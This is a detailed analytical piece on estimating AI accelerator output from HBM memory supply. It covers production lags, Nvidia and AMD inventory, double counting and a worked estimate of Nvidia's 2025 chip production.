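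The same method suits a chip count based on HBM, because combining the worst cases overstates the uncertainty. Suppose the supply estimate could be off by 15%, the designer's share by 5% and the average memory per chip by 10%. If all three errors pushed the count upwards, it would be about a third too high. Independent errors would often partly cancel out, leaving a typical combined error of about 19%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the supply and share estimates may both depend on one research firm's view of the market.

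Epoch AI's total for HBM shipped in AI chips measures bandwidth, not capacity. The total across Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei is 68 million to 75 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. This interval comes from varying the assumption about which version of each chip customers bought, so it may not cover every source of error.

Converting the total bandwidth to gigabytes gives only a broad range, because the ratio of bandwidth to capacity differs between chips. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory and 3.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the GB300 (the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own CPU) with 288 GB and 8 terabytes per second. If every chip had the H100's ratio, the total would be 1.6 to 1.8 billion GB. With the GB300's ratio, it would be 2.4 to 2.7 billion GB.

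### Rubin Ultra's shrinking memory

A forecast depends on an assumed design, which can change late. Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans to release in the second half of 2027, was supposed to have far more memory than any earlier accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* covered a version with 1 TB of HBM4E that Nvidia showed in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* had used the 1 TB figure in its forecast of 2027 HBM demand.

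According to Wccftech, Nvidia originally planned 16 stacks of 16 dies each, but yield problems led it to reduce each stack to 12 dies, for a total of 768 GB. Nvidia then seems to have dropped the package with four logic dies for one with two, according to a June report by Shilov (2026), *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. If two of the smaller packages replace each large one, the number of accelerators doubles with no increase in silicon or memory.

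In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering four memory options, with eight or twelve dies per stack and either HBM4 or HBM4E, because of the general DRAM shortage and doubts about when twelve-die HBM4E will be ready. Citing The Information, Kwon (2026) wrote in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that Nvidia had tested at least three samples, some with only 192 GB or 256 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* adds that some versions have fewer than 16 stacks.

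These reports fit together if the smaller package has eight stacks, with 3 GB in each HBM4 die and 4 GB in each HBM4E die:

| Possible design | GB per stack | GB per accelerator | Accelerators from 100 million GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 stacks, 16-die HBM4E | 64 | 1,024 | 98,000 |
| 8 stacks, 12-die HBM4E | 48 | 384 | 260,000 |
| 8 stacks, 12-die HBM4 | 36 | 288 | 347,000 |
| 8 stacks, 8-die HBM4E | 32 | 256 | 391,000 |
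| 8 stacks, 8-die HBM4 | 24 | 192 | 521,000 |

The eight-stack layout is an inference, but it reproduces both reported sample sizes. By September, Nvidia was reportedly leaning towards eight-die stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). Each chip could still have either 192 GB or 256 GB, and the smaller capacity would imply a third more chips from the same amount of memory.

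Smaller stacks would also let the number of accelerators grow faster than memory shipments. TrendForce expects HBM bit shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. If they grew by 55% while the average accelerator went from 288 GB to 256 GB, there would be enough memory for 74% more accelerators, though limits on logic or packaging could keep production below that. TrendForce reports that several cloud companies are also considering less memory for their own accelerators, so the effect may not be limited to Nvidia.

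### Why a chip count doesn't measure computing capacity

A B300 and a Rubin carry the same amount of memory, so a given supply of HBM is enough for the same number of either, but a Rubin does much more computing. SemiAnalysis puts the gain over the GB200 at about 3.5 times for calculations with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and 1.6 times for 16-bit numbers. AI developers use the shorter formats where they can because these are faster, though less precise.

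One way to compare different chips is to convert them into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of each model by its speed relative to an H100. The next table does this for 100 million GB of HBM, before packaging losses. It uses Nvidia's board specifications for the B200, B300 and Rubin, and assumes an H100 or H200 runs at about 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations per second) in 8-bit work and 1 petaflop in 16-bit work.

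| Model | Accelerators | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 1.25 million |
| H200 | 709,000 | 709,000 | 709,000 |
| B200 | 521,000 | 1.17 million | 1.17 million |
| B300 | 347,000 | 780,000 | 780,000 |
| Rubin | 347,000 | 3.0 million | 1.4 million |

Replacing B200s with B300s would cut the 8-bit computing capacity from a given amount of HBM by a third, because the B300 has 50% more memory but is no faster at 8-bit work. The B300 is better at 4-bit work and can hold larger models. Replacing B300s with Rubins would nearly quadruple 8-bit capacity with no change in the chip count.

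Even these equivalents leave out memory bandwidth. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that Nvidia lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second but kept its capacity at 288 GB. For work that depends on bandwidth, a fleet of Rubins would be about 13% slower than buyers had expected, with the same number of chips and the same amount of HBM.

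## Correcting for production lags, inventory and double counting

An HBM count gives the number of accelerators the memory could supply, but the designer sells them weeks or months later, and sometimes can't sell them at all. Comparing the count with reported sales therefore requires correcting for the delay and for the inventory that builds up in the meantime. Both corrections make it easy to count the same chip twice.

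### From packaging to sale

Epoch AI assumes that HBM enters a package about eight weeks before the designer sells the finished accelerator. This is the low end of its range of eight to sixteen weeks, so if the assumption is wrong, the true delay is probably longer.

A quarter has 13 weeks. If Nvidia sells chips at an even rate, those it sells in the first eight weeks got their memory in the previous quarter, and those it sells in the last five got theirs in the same quarter. That is a split of 62% to 38%, which Epoch AI rounds to two-thirds and one-third:

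*HBM used in a quarter = ⅓ × HBM in chips sold that quarter + ⅔ × HBM in chips sold the next quarter*

An analyst who starts from HBM shipments applies the rule in the other direction: chips sold in a quarter contain about a third of that quarter's HBM and two-thirds of the previous quarter's. World HBM revenue was $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $11.2 billion in the fourth. If packaging lines used the memory as soon as it arrived, the chips sold in the fourth quarter contained about $10.1 billion of it. Ignoring the lag would overestimate chips sold by 11%. With a sixteen-week lag, some of the memory would date from the second quarter, and the error would be 23%.

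The error is smaller over a whole year because only HBM shipped near the end of each year is counted in the wrong year. Allowing for an eight-week lag reduces the estimated value of HBM in chips sold during 2025 from $35.1 billion to $32.6 billion, so ignoring the lag overstates the year's sales by about 8%. When HBM output falls from one quarter to the next, as it did in early 2025, ignoring the lag makes the quarterly estimate too low.

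The split is different for Nvidia because its fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters. Its quarter to 25 January 2026 began on 27 October, so with an eight-week lag, the chips it sold in that quarter were fitted with memory between 1 September and 30 November. Only a third of that period falls in the third calendar quarter. An analyst who treated the fiscal quarter as October to December and applied the two-thirds rule would date the memory about a month too early. Epoch AI avoids this error by spreading Nvidia's sales over calendar quarters first.

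### Where the memory waits

The eight weeks begin when a stack enters a package, not when SK Hynix ships it. A stack can wait in four places before anyone buys the accelerator:

| Where the HBM is | Counted as shipped? | In a finished accelerator? | Entry in the designer's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory maker's warehouse | No | No | None |
| Buyer's warehouse | Yes | No | Raw materials |
| Packaging, assembly and testing | Yes | Not yet | Work in process |
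| Finished chip without a buyer | Yes | Yes | Finished goods |

The memory maker's own inventory matters mainly for forecasts based on wafer capacity, because revenue and shipment figures exclude it. Export records can include some of it.

Google and Amazon don't have useful inventory figures, because outside partners hold their chips until delivery. Epoch AI instead projects their sales one quarter ahead and works backwards from those projections. It projected that Amazon would sell 390,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2026, give or take 30%. Epoch AI does not model HBM that the partners have bought but not yet packaged, so it probably underestimates how much memory the two companies' chips used.

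Nvidia does publish a breakdown. These are the balances from the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August, with the cost of the goods it sold in the following three months for comparison:

| | 25 January 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
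| Total inventory | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Cost of revenue, next quarter | $20.5 billion | $29.2 billion |

The last figure follows from Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion and gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026.

Total inventory had already doubled in the year to January, from $10.1 billion, according to *NVIDIA Corporation, consolidated financial statements, FY2024 to FY2026*. It then rose by another 48% in six months. Sales grew almost as fast, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that chips were piling up unsold. Both in January and six months later, the stock was worth slightly more than the next quarter's cost of revenue.

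The inventory mix changed much more than the total. Raw materials tripled while finished goods fell by more than a fifth. OpenCapital's *Raw materials* gives $6.65 billion for April, when Nvidia reported total inventory of $25.8 billion. Raw materials therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the increase from January to April and four-fifths of the increase from April to July. Nvidia was collecting parts faster than it was assembling them, as one would expect just before a launch as big as Rubin's.

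The eight-week lag covers only packaging, assembly and testing, so it leaves out any time a finished chip waits for a buyer. In January, Nvidia's finished goods were worth about $6.3 billion, excluding H200s that it couldn't sell to China. That is four weeks' worth of the next quarter's cost of revenue, so the full lag was probably closer to twelve weeks. By July, finished goods were down to two or three weeks' worth, depending on how many of those H200s Nvidia still held, which would make the lag ten or eleven weeks. With a twelve-week lag, 92% of the HBM in a quarter's sales dates from the quarter before, instead of two-thirds.

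### From dollars at cost to chips

Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so an analyst has to divide by production cost instead of price:

*chips = inventory at cost × GPU share ÷ production cost per chip*

Nvidia's inventory includes networking equipment, gaming cards and other products, so Epoch AI uses GPUs' share of revenue, 70% to 80%, to estimate their share of inventory. It estimates production cost by adding up the logic dies, HBM, packaging and smaller parts, with an allowance for packages that fail. The result is $3,480 for an H200 and about $6,400 for a B200. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory in a B300 brings its cost to roughly $7,800.

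Take finished goods in January. Epoch AI first removes 700,000 unsold H200s, worth $2.4 billion, leaving $6.3 billion. Three-quarters of that is $4.75 billion. It assumes that 75% of the remaining chips were B300s and 25% were B200s, for an average cost of about $7,500:

*$4.75 billion ÷ $7,500 ≈ 635,000 Blackwells*

Dividing by an average selling price of $41,500 instead would give only 115,000.

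Work in process takes an extra step, because some of those chips don't have memory yet. Going by how long chips spend at each stage, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of unfinished chips already contain HBM, with a range of 55% to 82%. Logic accounts for about 13% of the cost of AI chip components in its model, so a Blackwell that has only its logic dies would have cost around $1,000. With an 80–20 mix of B300s and B200s, a packaged one costs about $7,550. GPUs' three-quarters share of the balance is $6.6 billion:

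*$6.6 billion ÷ (0.7 × $7,550 + 0.3 × $1,000) ≈ 1.18 million unfinished chips*

About 830,000 of those would contain HBM. The 70% assumption has little effect on this number, because packaged chips make up nearly all the value whether the share is 55% or 82%. The estimate would be 790,000 at 55% and 850,000 at 82%.

Raw materials are the least certain. Epoch AI assumes that half of the GPU-related balance is HBM, which comes to $1.4 billion in January.

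| Nvidia's inventory, January 2026 | Chips | HBM (million GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Enough memory for 330,000 B300s | 95 |
| Work in process, with HBM | 830,000 Blackwells | 223 |
| Finished goods | 635,000 Blackwells | 168 |
| Finished goods, unsold H200s | 700,000 H200s | 99 |

Together, these total about 585 million GB. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory would be worth $8.8 billion, almost 80% of the world's HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

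### Which assumptions matter most

The estimated number of finished chips depends most on the assumed production cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the cost of revenue for a Blackwell that sells for $41,500 is around $10,400, well above the $7,500 used in the calculation. The difference may come from warranties, write-downs and server parts that Epoch AI's component costs don't include. If Nvidia's inventory value includes some of those parts, the estimate of 635,000 finished Blackwells could be as low as 460,000. Moving the GPU share from 75% to either end of its range changes the estimate by only 7%.

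The estimate also depends on the order of the steps. If we apply the 75% share to all finished goods before subtracting the H200s, the number of Blackwells falls to about 555,000. Epoch AI's description is consistent with either order.

Epoch AI also contradicts itself on work in process. Epoch AI's FAQ describes the Blackwells in process at the end of the third quarter of 2025 as having used logic wafers but no packaging or HBM. For the January balance, at least, that can't be right. At $1,000 each, $6.6 billion would pay for the logic in 6.6 million chips, more than twice as many Blackwells as Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Most of the money must have gone on something more expensive, and HBM is the obvious candidate. (The FAQ also gives a twelve-week lag for logic, where the full methodology gives ten, but this doesn't affect the HBM estimate.)

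The figure of 830,000 unfinished chips fits Nvidia's later sales reasonably well. If chips spend eight weeks in packaging and testing, Nvidia was finishing about 104,000 a week, or 1.35 million a quarter. Its revenue from February to April 2026 was $81.6 billion. If 75% of that came from GPUs at an average of $41,800 each, it sold about 1.46 million. The two numbers share the GPU assumption, so they aren't fully independent, but a large error in the production cost of unfinished chips would have pushed them further apart.

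The date of the balance adds a smaller error. Some of the chips in process on 25 January got their memory after New Year, and Epoch AI acknowledges that counting them in 2025 may overstate HBM use in the fourth quarter. However, some chips that were in process at New Year had been sold by 25 January, so the balance omits them. If an analyst adds the January balance to sales through December, these two errors largely cancel, and the remaining error is the growth in stock over those weeks.

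For 2026, the assumption about raw materials matters most. If half of the GPU-related balance was still HBM in July, Nvidia had added about $2.8 billion of unused HBM since January. World HBM revenue over those six months was perhaps $25 billion, so an analyst who assumed that all the HBM sold went into accelerators would overestimate production by about a tenth. With HBM shares of 30% and 70%, Epoch AI's limits, the added stock would be 7% and 16% of supply. I suspect HBM's share of the balance has fallen, because the price of the ordinary DRAM that Nvidia buys for its server processors has risen sharply.

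### Chips that export controls left unsold

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of its Hopper GPUs, for the Chinese market. New US restrictions stopped sales in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. At the production cost of about $2,900 per chip in Epoch AI's cost model, that is between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range, which is some of the best evidence that the model's production costs are realistic. Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the unsold inventory equaled nearly two quarters of sales.

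Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished most of these H20s between January and April 2025, with the most in March. Moving each month's output back eight weeks puts about 47% of their HBM in the last quarter of 2024 and the rest in the first quarter of 2025. An analyst using only sales data would miss all of this memory.

Nvidia seems to have sold few of the written-down H20s. In August 2025 it reported selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, or around 55,000 chips if each sold for $12,000.

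Nvidia apparently hoped to sell the 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 to China once the US government allowed it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter, as its factories were switching to Blackwell. The US began reviewing H200 export applications case by case in January 2026, but China then restricted imports. Nvidia shipped the first few in August and still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

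Most of the stock probably remains unsold. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Interim chief executive Colette Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

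At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 per Hopper, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 chips. Subtracting these from the original 700,000 leaves roughly 600,000, which matches the reported stock in Hong Kong. The match may be partly coincidence, since Nvidia could have made more H200s in 2026 or sold some elsewhere. But the 600,000 chips can't have been included in Nvidia's China revenue for that quarter, because they would have brought in at least $13 billion.

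Nvidia's write-down of its H20s removed their value from the balance sheet, so they do not appear in its finished goods for January 2026 and an analyst has to add them to production separately. The H200s were still in finished goods at cost. An analyst who adds 700,000 H200s therefore has to subtract their $2.4 billion from finished goods before converting the rest into Blackwells. Otherwise the estimate counts the H200s twice, the second time as about 245,000 Blackwells that do not exist.

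### Counting the same chip twice

The imaginary Blackwells are an example of double counting. Analysts combine company accounts, customs records and press reports, and the same accelerator can appear in all three.

| What gets counted twice | Signs of the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier sales and distributor resales | Server makers' sales rise in step with the chip designer's, a few weeks later | Count sales at one point in the chain |
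| Exports and re-exports | A place exports accelerators that it doesn't make | Count only exports from the country of manufacture |
| Unfinished chips and their later sale | The estimate adds inventory to sales from the months after the balance date | Use one or the other for each chip |
| Written-down chips and their later sale | The company reverses part of a write-down, or its margin jumps | Count the whole batch when it was built |
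| Logic dies and accelerators | The count is a multiple of other estimates, and the implied price is too low | Divide by the dies in each package |
| Overlapping orders | Orders far exceed supply, or customers cancel many of them | Count deliveries |

A simple first test is to multiply the number of accelerators by the memory in each and compare the result with world HBM supply. This catches only large errors. The four big American designers used about 90% of HBM by value in 2025. Counting all of Nvidia's chips twice would raise that share to 159%, which is impossible, but counting all of AMD's twice would raise it only to 97%, which is plausible enough for the error to go unnoticed.

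**Resales.** Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies. Suppose it sells 8,000 GPUs to a server maker, which builds 1,000 servers and sells them through a distributor to a cloud company. Nvidia, the server maker and the distributor each report a sale, and adding these gives 24,000 GPUs. The error could be large because most Nvidia chips reach their users through such intermediaries. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete H100 servers made up only 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling most of the rest. Adding Broadcom's sales of TPUs to Google to the TPUs in Google's data centres would also count the same chips twice. Nvidia rents back some of the GPUs it has sold, so adding its cloud capacity to its sales would double-count those too.

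**Re-exports.** TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licensing arrangement for China includes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to Chinese buyers. A chip that takes this route and then passes through Hong Kong can appear in the exports of Taiwan, the United States and Hong Kong. Adding up all three would count 10,000 H200s as 30,000. Memory has the same problem. A stack that goes from Korea to Malaysia and then to Taiwan is exported twice before it reaches a package, and a third time inside the accelerator. Nvidia's regional figures don't help trace these routes because they assign revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, which may be neither where the chips went nor where the final user is.

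AMD had about $4.8 billion of work in process (unfinished chips) at the end of 2025. Some of this was for Instinct accelerators, many of which AMD sold in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI knew AMD's sales for that quarter when it made its estimate, so it shifted them eight weeks earlier and left out the work in process. Adding both would have counted many of the same accelerators twice, and the error could have been large. If Instinct made up 40% of AMD's inventory, as Epoch AI assumes, and HBM made up 60% of the cost of the Instinct inventory, the work in process contained up to $1.2 billion of HBM. Epoch AI attributes only about $2.5 billion of HBM to AMD for all of 2025.

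It did include AMD's finished goods, but used the balance from 28 March 2026. Chips in that balance had not been sold when the quarter ended, so the sales figures couldn't have included them. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods on that date. Instinct accelerators could make up 15% to 70% of that, or $0.4 billion to $1.75 billion at cost. Unlike Nvidia, AMD had good reasons to have unsold accelerators. Demand for its MI325X had been weaker than expected, and its data-centre AI revenue fell between the two quarters.

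For Nvidia, Epoch AI had no sales figures for early 2026, so it used the January inventory to stand in for them. Now that Nvidia has published those results, an updated estimate should replace the inventory with the chips sold from it. For a company with good records at both ends of the period, a third option is to skip the lag entirely:

*chips built = chips sold + chips in closing inventory − chips in opening inventory*

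The easiest mistake in correcting for inventory is probably forgetting to subtract the opening stock. Nvidia began its 2026 fiscal year with $10.1 billion of inventory, so adding all of the closing $21.4 billion to the year's sales would count the chips in the opening stock as new production. Chips that the company has written down need a separate line.

Chips that are written down and later sold can be counted twice. The round of export controls that hit the H20 also stopped sales of the MI308X, which AMD had designed for China. AMD wrote down $800 million of inventory in the second quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter it obtained licences, sold some of the chips and reversed $360 million of the write-down. An analyst who added these sales to the written-down inventory would count about 145 chips for every 100 in the original batch. Epoch AI dates the whole batch to late 2024 and early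 2025, when AMD built it, and removes the MI308X sales from the fourth quarter. The reversal is the most reliable sign of this error. A jump in gross margin is another, because chips already written off bring in revenue at almost no recorded cost.

Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counted logic dies, and each Blackwell package has two. A price check would have exposed the double counting even if nobody had known this. At $37,000 each, 6 million accelerators would have brought in $222 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all AI computing products between February and October 2025 was $111 billion, and Blackwell's first big quarter before that added only $11 billion. Rubin also has two logic dies per package, so the same confusion could easily come up again.

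A cloud company that needs 100,000 accelerators may ask two server makers for 100,000 each and cancel whichever order looks slower. Both server makers pass the request on to Nvidia, so demand appears to be 200,000.

The H200 licences show how much permissions and orders can differ from deliveries. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten had the full allowance, the total would be 1 million chips. Beijing reportedly approved fewer than 200,000. Adding the two figures to get up to 1.2 million would double-count chips, because any H200 entering the mainland needed permission from both governments. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it had sold about 100,000.

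## A worked estimate of Nvidia's 2025 production

Nvidia's 2025 output is a good test of the method because the company took most of the year's HBM and analysts have estimated its chip sales separately from its revenue. The estimate starts with a world HBM market of $35 billion. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of that spending at 68%, or $23.8 billion. Dividing this by the price Nvidia paid per gigabyte gives the number of gigabytes it bought.

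### Choosing a price

Epoch AI's cost model for the B200 uses $14 to $17 per gigabyte for HBM3E, with $15 as the most likely value. Two TrendForce forecasts provide a check. In May 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM shipments to pass 30 billion gigabits in 2026, and in October, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM use to grow by more than 70% in 2026. Together they imply shipments of about 17.6 billion gigabits, or 2.2 billion GB, in 2025. Dividing $35 billion by 2.2 billion GB gives $15.90 per gigabyte. The true average may have been lower, because TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) later revised 2025 shipments upwards.

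Reported prices for individual stacks are much lower. Notebookcheck reports that SK Hynix charged Nvidia about $350 for a twelve-die HBM3E stack and that Samsung charged about $250. At 36 GB per stack, those prices are $9.70 and $6.90 per gigabyte. At the end of December 2025, Asia Business Daily reported prices of about $300 for an eight-die stack ($12.50 per gigabyte) and $300 to $500 for a twelve-die stack ($8.30 to $13.90 per gigabyte).

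These quotes don't fit the other figures. At $10 per gigabyte, Nvidia's $23.8 billion would have bought 2.4 billion GB, more than TrendForce's forecasts imply for the whole world. The middle case therefore uses $15, though the stack prices suggest this could be too high.

### The average chip and the simple division

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. The split below is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's figures for shorter periods:

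| Model | Chips sold | GB per chip | Million GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.50 million | 96 | 48 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.70 million | 140 | 98 |
| B200 | 1.75 million | 192 | 336 |
| B300 | 1.55 million | 288 | 446 |
| Total | 4.50 million | 206 (average) | 928 |

The Blackwell rows start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s sold through October 2025. About 200,000 of the B200s probably belong to 2024, and November and December added roughly 950,000 Blackwells, mostly B300s. The Hopper row is the least certain, because for most of the year it is based only on Hopper's share of revenue.

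With these figures, the simple calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's spending on HBM | $35 billion × 68% | $23.8 billion |
| Memory bought | $23.8 billion ÷ $15 per GB | 1,587 million GB |
| Accelerators | 1,587 million GB ÷ 206 GB | 7.7 million |

The result is 71% above Epoch AI's sales estimate, so treating HBM purchases as sales would have overstated Nvidia's sales by 3.2 million chips.

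### Where the rest of the memory went

Much of the difference was in chips that Nvidia had built, or was still building, but hadn't sold. The next table uses the inventory estimates from the January 2026 accounts and counts only memory that Nvidia bought or used in 2025.

| | Accelerators (millions) | Memory (million GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2025 | 4.50 | 928 |
| Less those packaged in 2024 | −0.86 | −127 |
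| H20s stranded by export controls | 0.34 | 33 |
| Unsold H200s | 0.63 | 89 |
| Finished Blackwells in inventory | 0.64 | 168 |
| Unfinished chips that contain HBM | 0.83 | 223 |
| Working packages | 6.08 | 1,314 |
| Memory lost in failed packages | – | 129 |
| HBM in raw materials | – | 95 |
| Total explained | 6.08 | 1,538 |
| Unexplained | 0.2 | 49 |

The second row allows for the production lag. Chips sold in the first quarter of 2025 held about 190 million GB, two-thirds of which had entered packages the year before. The same lag explains why the table includes only about half of the 650,000 stranded H20s and 90% of the 700,000 H200s.

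About 3% of the memory remains unexplained, but this close match is partly luck. The table assumes a packaging yield of 97% for Hoppers and 90% for Blackwells. Epoch AI's B200 cost model uses a range of 65% to 95% for Blackwell's packaging yield, and in its later methodology that yield improves during 2025. If the Blackwell yield were 95%, the unexplained memory would rise to 113 million GB, or 7% of the total. If it were 80%, the table would account for 104 million GB more than Nvidia bought.

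The balance would also change if the estimate used Nvidia's own sales figure of 3 million Blackwells through October, which is about 460,000 higher than Epoch AI's. The extra chips would need another 116 million GB of HBM, including packaging losses, which would turn the small surplus into a shortfall of 67 million GB. Any loose HBM stacks that Nvidia already held in January 2025 would have the opposite effect, because less of the year's purchases would have gone into raw materials inventory and more would be unexplained.

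### Low, middle and high cases

After these corrections, the method estimates how many working packages received their memory in 2025. Nvidia finished most of them that year and some early in 2026. The calculation is:

*accelerators = (HBM spending − HBM in raw materials) ÷ price per GB × packaging yield ÷ average GB*

The average is 216 GB instead of 206 GB because the chips in inventory at the end of the year were mostly Blackwells. The last column shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values.

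| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case | Accelerators if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World HBM market | $35 billion | $35 billion | $36 billion | 6.3–6.5 million |
| Nvidia's share | 65% | 68% | 70% | 6.0–6.5 million |
| HBM in raw materials | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 6.1–6.4 million |
| Price per GB | $17 | $15 | $12.50 | 5.5–7.5 million |
| Packaging yield | 85% | 91% | 95% | 5.9–6.6 million |
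| Average GB per chip | 230 | 216 | 205 | 5.9–6.6 million |
| Accelerators | 4.5 million | 6.3 million | 9.0 million | |

The estimate is most sensitive to price. Varying the price across its range changes the estimate by 2 million accelerators, while varying any other input across its range changes it by no more than about 700,000. A price of $10, close to the SK Hynix quote, would give 9.4 million accelerators with the other inputs unchanged. An analyst with a limited market research budget should probably spend it on contract prices.

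If the errors are independent, the range narrows to about 5.3 million to 7.6 million.

The low case happens to match Epoch AI's figure of 4.5 million sales. This match doesn't support the low case, because Nvidia's inventory grew too much during 2025 for packages and sales to be equal.

### Circular reasoning

Epoch AI's own estimate of Nvidia's HBM use in 2025 is $24.3 billion, very close to the $23.8 billion used here. It would be tempting to start from that figure, divide by price and memory per chip, and take agreement with Epoch AI's chip count as confirmation. But Epoch AI calculates HBM use from the number of chips, *N*, the memory in each, *h*, the price, *p*, and the packaging yield, *y*:

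*HBM spending = N × h × p ÷ y*

Solving this for *N* returns the chip count that Epoch AI started with. If that count were 20% too high, Epoch AI's HBM figure would also be 20% too high, and the two would still agree.

TrendForce's 68% figure does not depend on Epoch AI's chip count, but it may depend on TrendForce's own. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) lists a breakdown of HBM demand among AI chip makers "Based on Chip Shipments". If the 68% comes from the same model, multiplying it by the market size and dividing by memory per chip partly recovers TrendForce's estimate of how many chips Nvidia shipped.

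This problem affects shares less than totals, because overestimating every designer's shipments by 20% would leave the shares unchanged. An error that affected only Nvidia's shipments would still make the shares wrong.

| Input | Main source | Independent of Nvidia chip estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| World HBM market | Micron, Goldman Sachs | Mostly |
| Nvidia's share | TrendForce | Probably not |
| Price per GB | Press and analyst reports | Yes |
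| Memory in each model | Nvidia's specifications | Yes |
| Product mix | Epoch AI's sales model | No |
| Value of inventory | Nvidia's accounts | Yes |
| Chips in inventory | Epoch AI's cost model | Partly |

TrendForce's 68% and Epoch AI's 69% probably both start from shipments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Their figures for AMD differ more, at 10% and 7% respectively. A difference of three percentage points would change an estimate of Nvidia's output by about 4%, but it changes AMD's by more than 40%, so the method works much less well for small designers.

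SK Hynix's accounts are a better check on Nvidia's spending. Bizhankook's *SK Hynix Revenue from 'Single Customer' Increases 2.1x* (2026) reports that one customer, which the industry widely identifies as Nvidia, bought 23.26 trillion won (about $16.4 billion at the year's average exchange rate) of products from SK Hynix in 2025. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year* (2026) adds that SK Hynix supplied most of Nvidia's HBM3E.

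If all of that revenue was from HBM, and SK Hynix supplied 60% to 75% of the HBM Nvidia bought, Nvidia spent $22 billion to $27 billion on HBM. If a tenth of the revenue came from other memory, the range is $20 billion to $25 billion. TrendForce's figure of $23.8 billion falls inside both ranges. The supply shares are assumptions, but the calculation does not depend on a chip count.

*AI chip components documentation* explains that Epoch AI also checks its sales model against component supply, but this check catches only large errors. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. At 96 GB per chip and $15 per gigabyte, the 1.1 million chips it removed would have used about $1.6 billion of HBM. That is 3% of the world market for 2024 and 2025 combined, too little for an analyst checking total HBM supply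 to have questioned the original estimate.

### Checking against packaging

Packaging gives another way to test the middle estimate of 6.3 million. Commonly cited figures are about 29 Hopper packages or 16 Blackwell packages per CoWoS wafer. If 28% of the accelerators were Hoppers (including H20s) and the rest were Blackwells, with the same packaging yields as before, Nvidia needed about 377,000 wafers.

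Epoch AI's estimate is also 377,000 wafers. The exact match is a coincidence, since at 15 Blackwells per wafer instead of 16, the requirement would be 398,000. The match also doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because Epoch AI calculates its wafer and HBM figures from the same chip count.

Outside estimates are more useful. SemiMedia (2025) reported in January that Nvidia would account for 63% of the year's CoWoS demand, and TrendForce put the share at over 60%. Epoch AI's estimate of 377,000 wafers for Nvidia is 59% of its estimate of supply, which implies a total of about 644,000. Applying 60% and 63% to that total gives 386,000 to 406,000 wafers, enough for 6.4 million to 6.8 million accelerators.

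These estimates share some weaknesses. Both outside shares are forecasts of demand, and TrendForce noted that customers had previously overbooked. SemiMedia and Epoch AI use the same range for TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025, 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, so they probably share a source. DIGITIMES expected Amkor and ASE, another packaging contractor, to reach a combined 17,000 wafers a month by then, which a count of TSMC's capacity would miss. For 2024, at least, JP Morgan's separate estimate of Nvidia's use, 192,000 wafers, is close to Epoch AI's 187,000.

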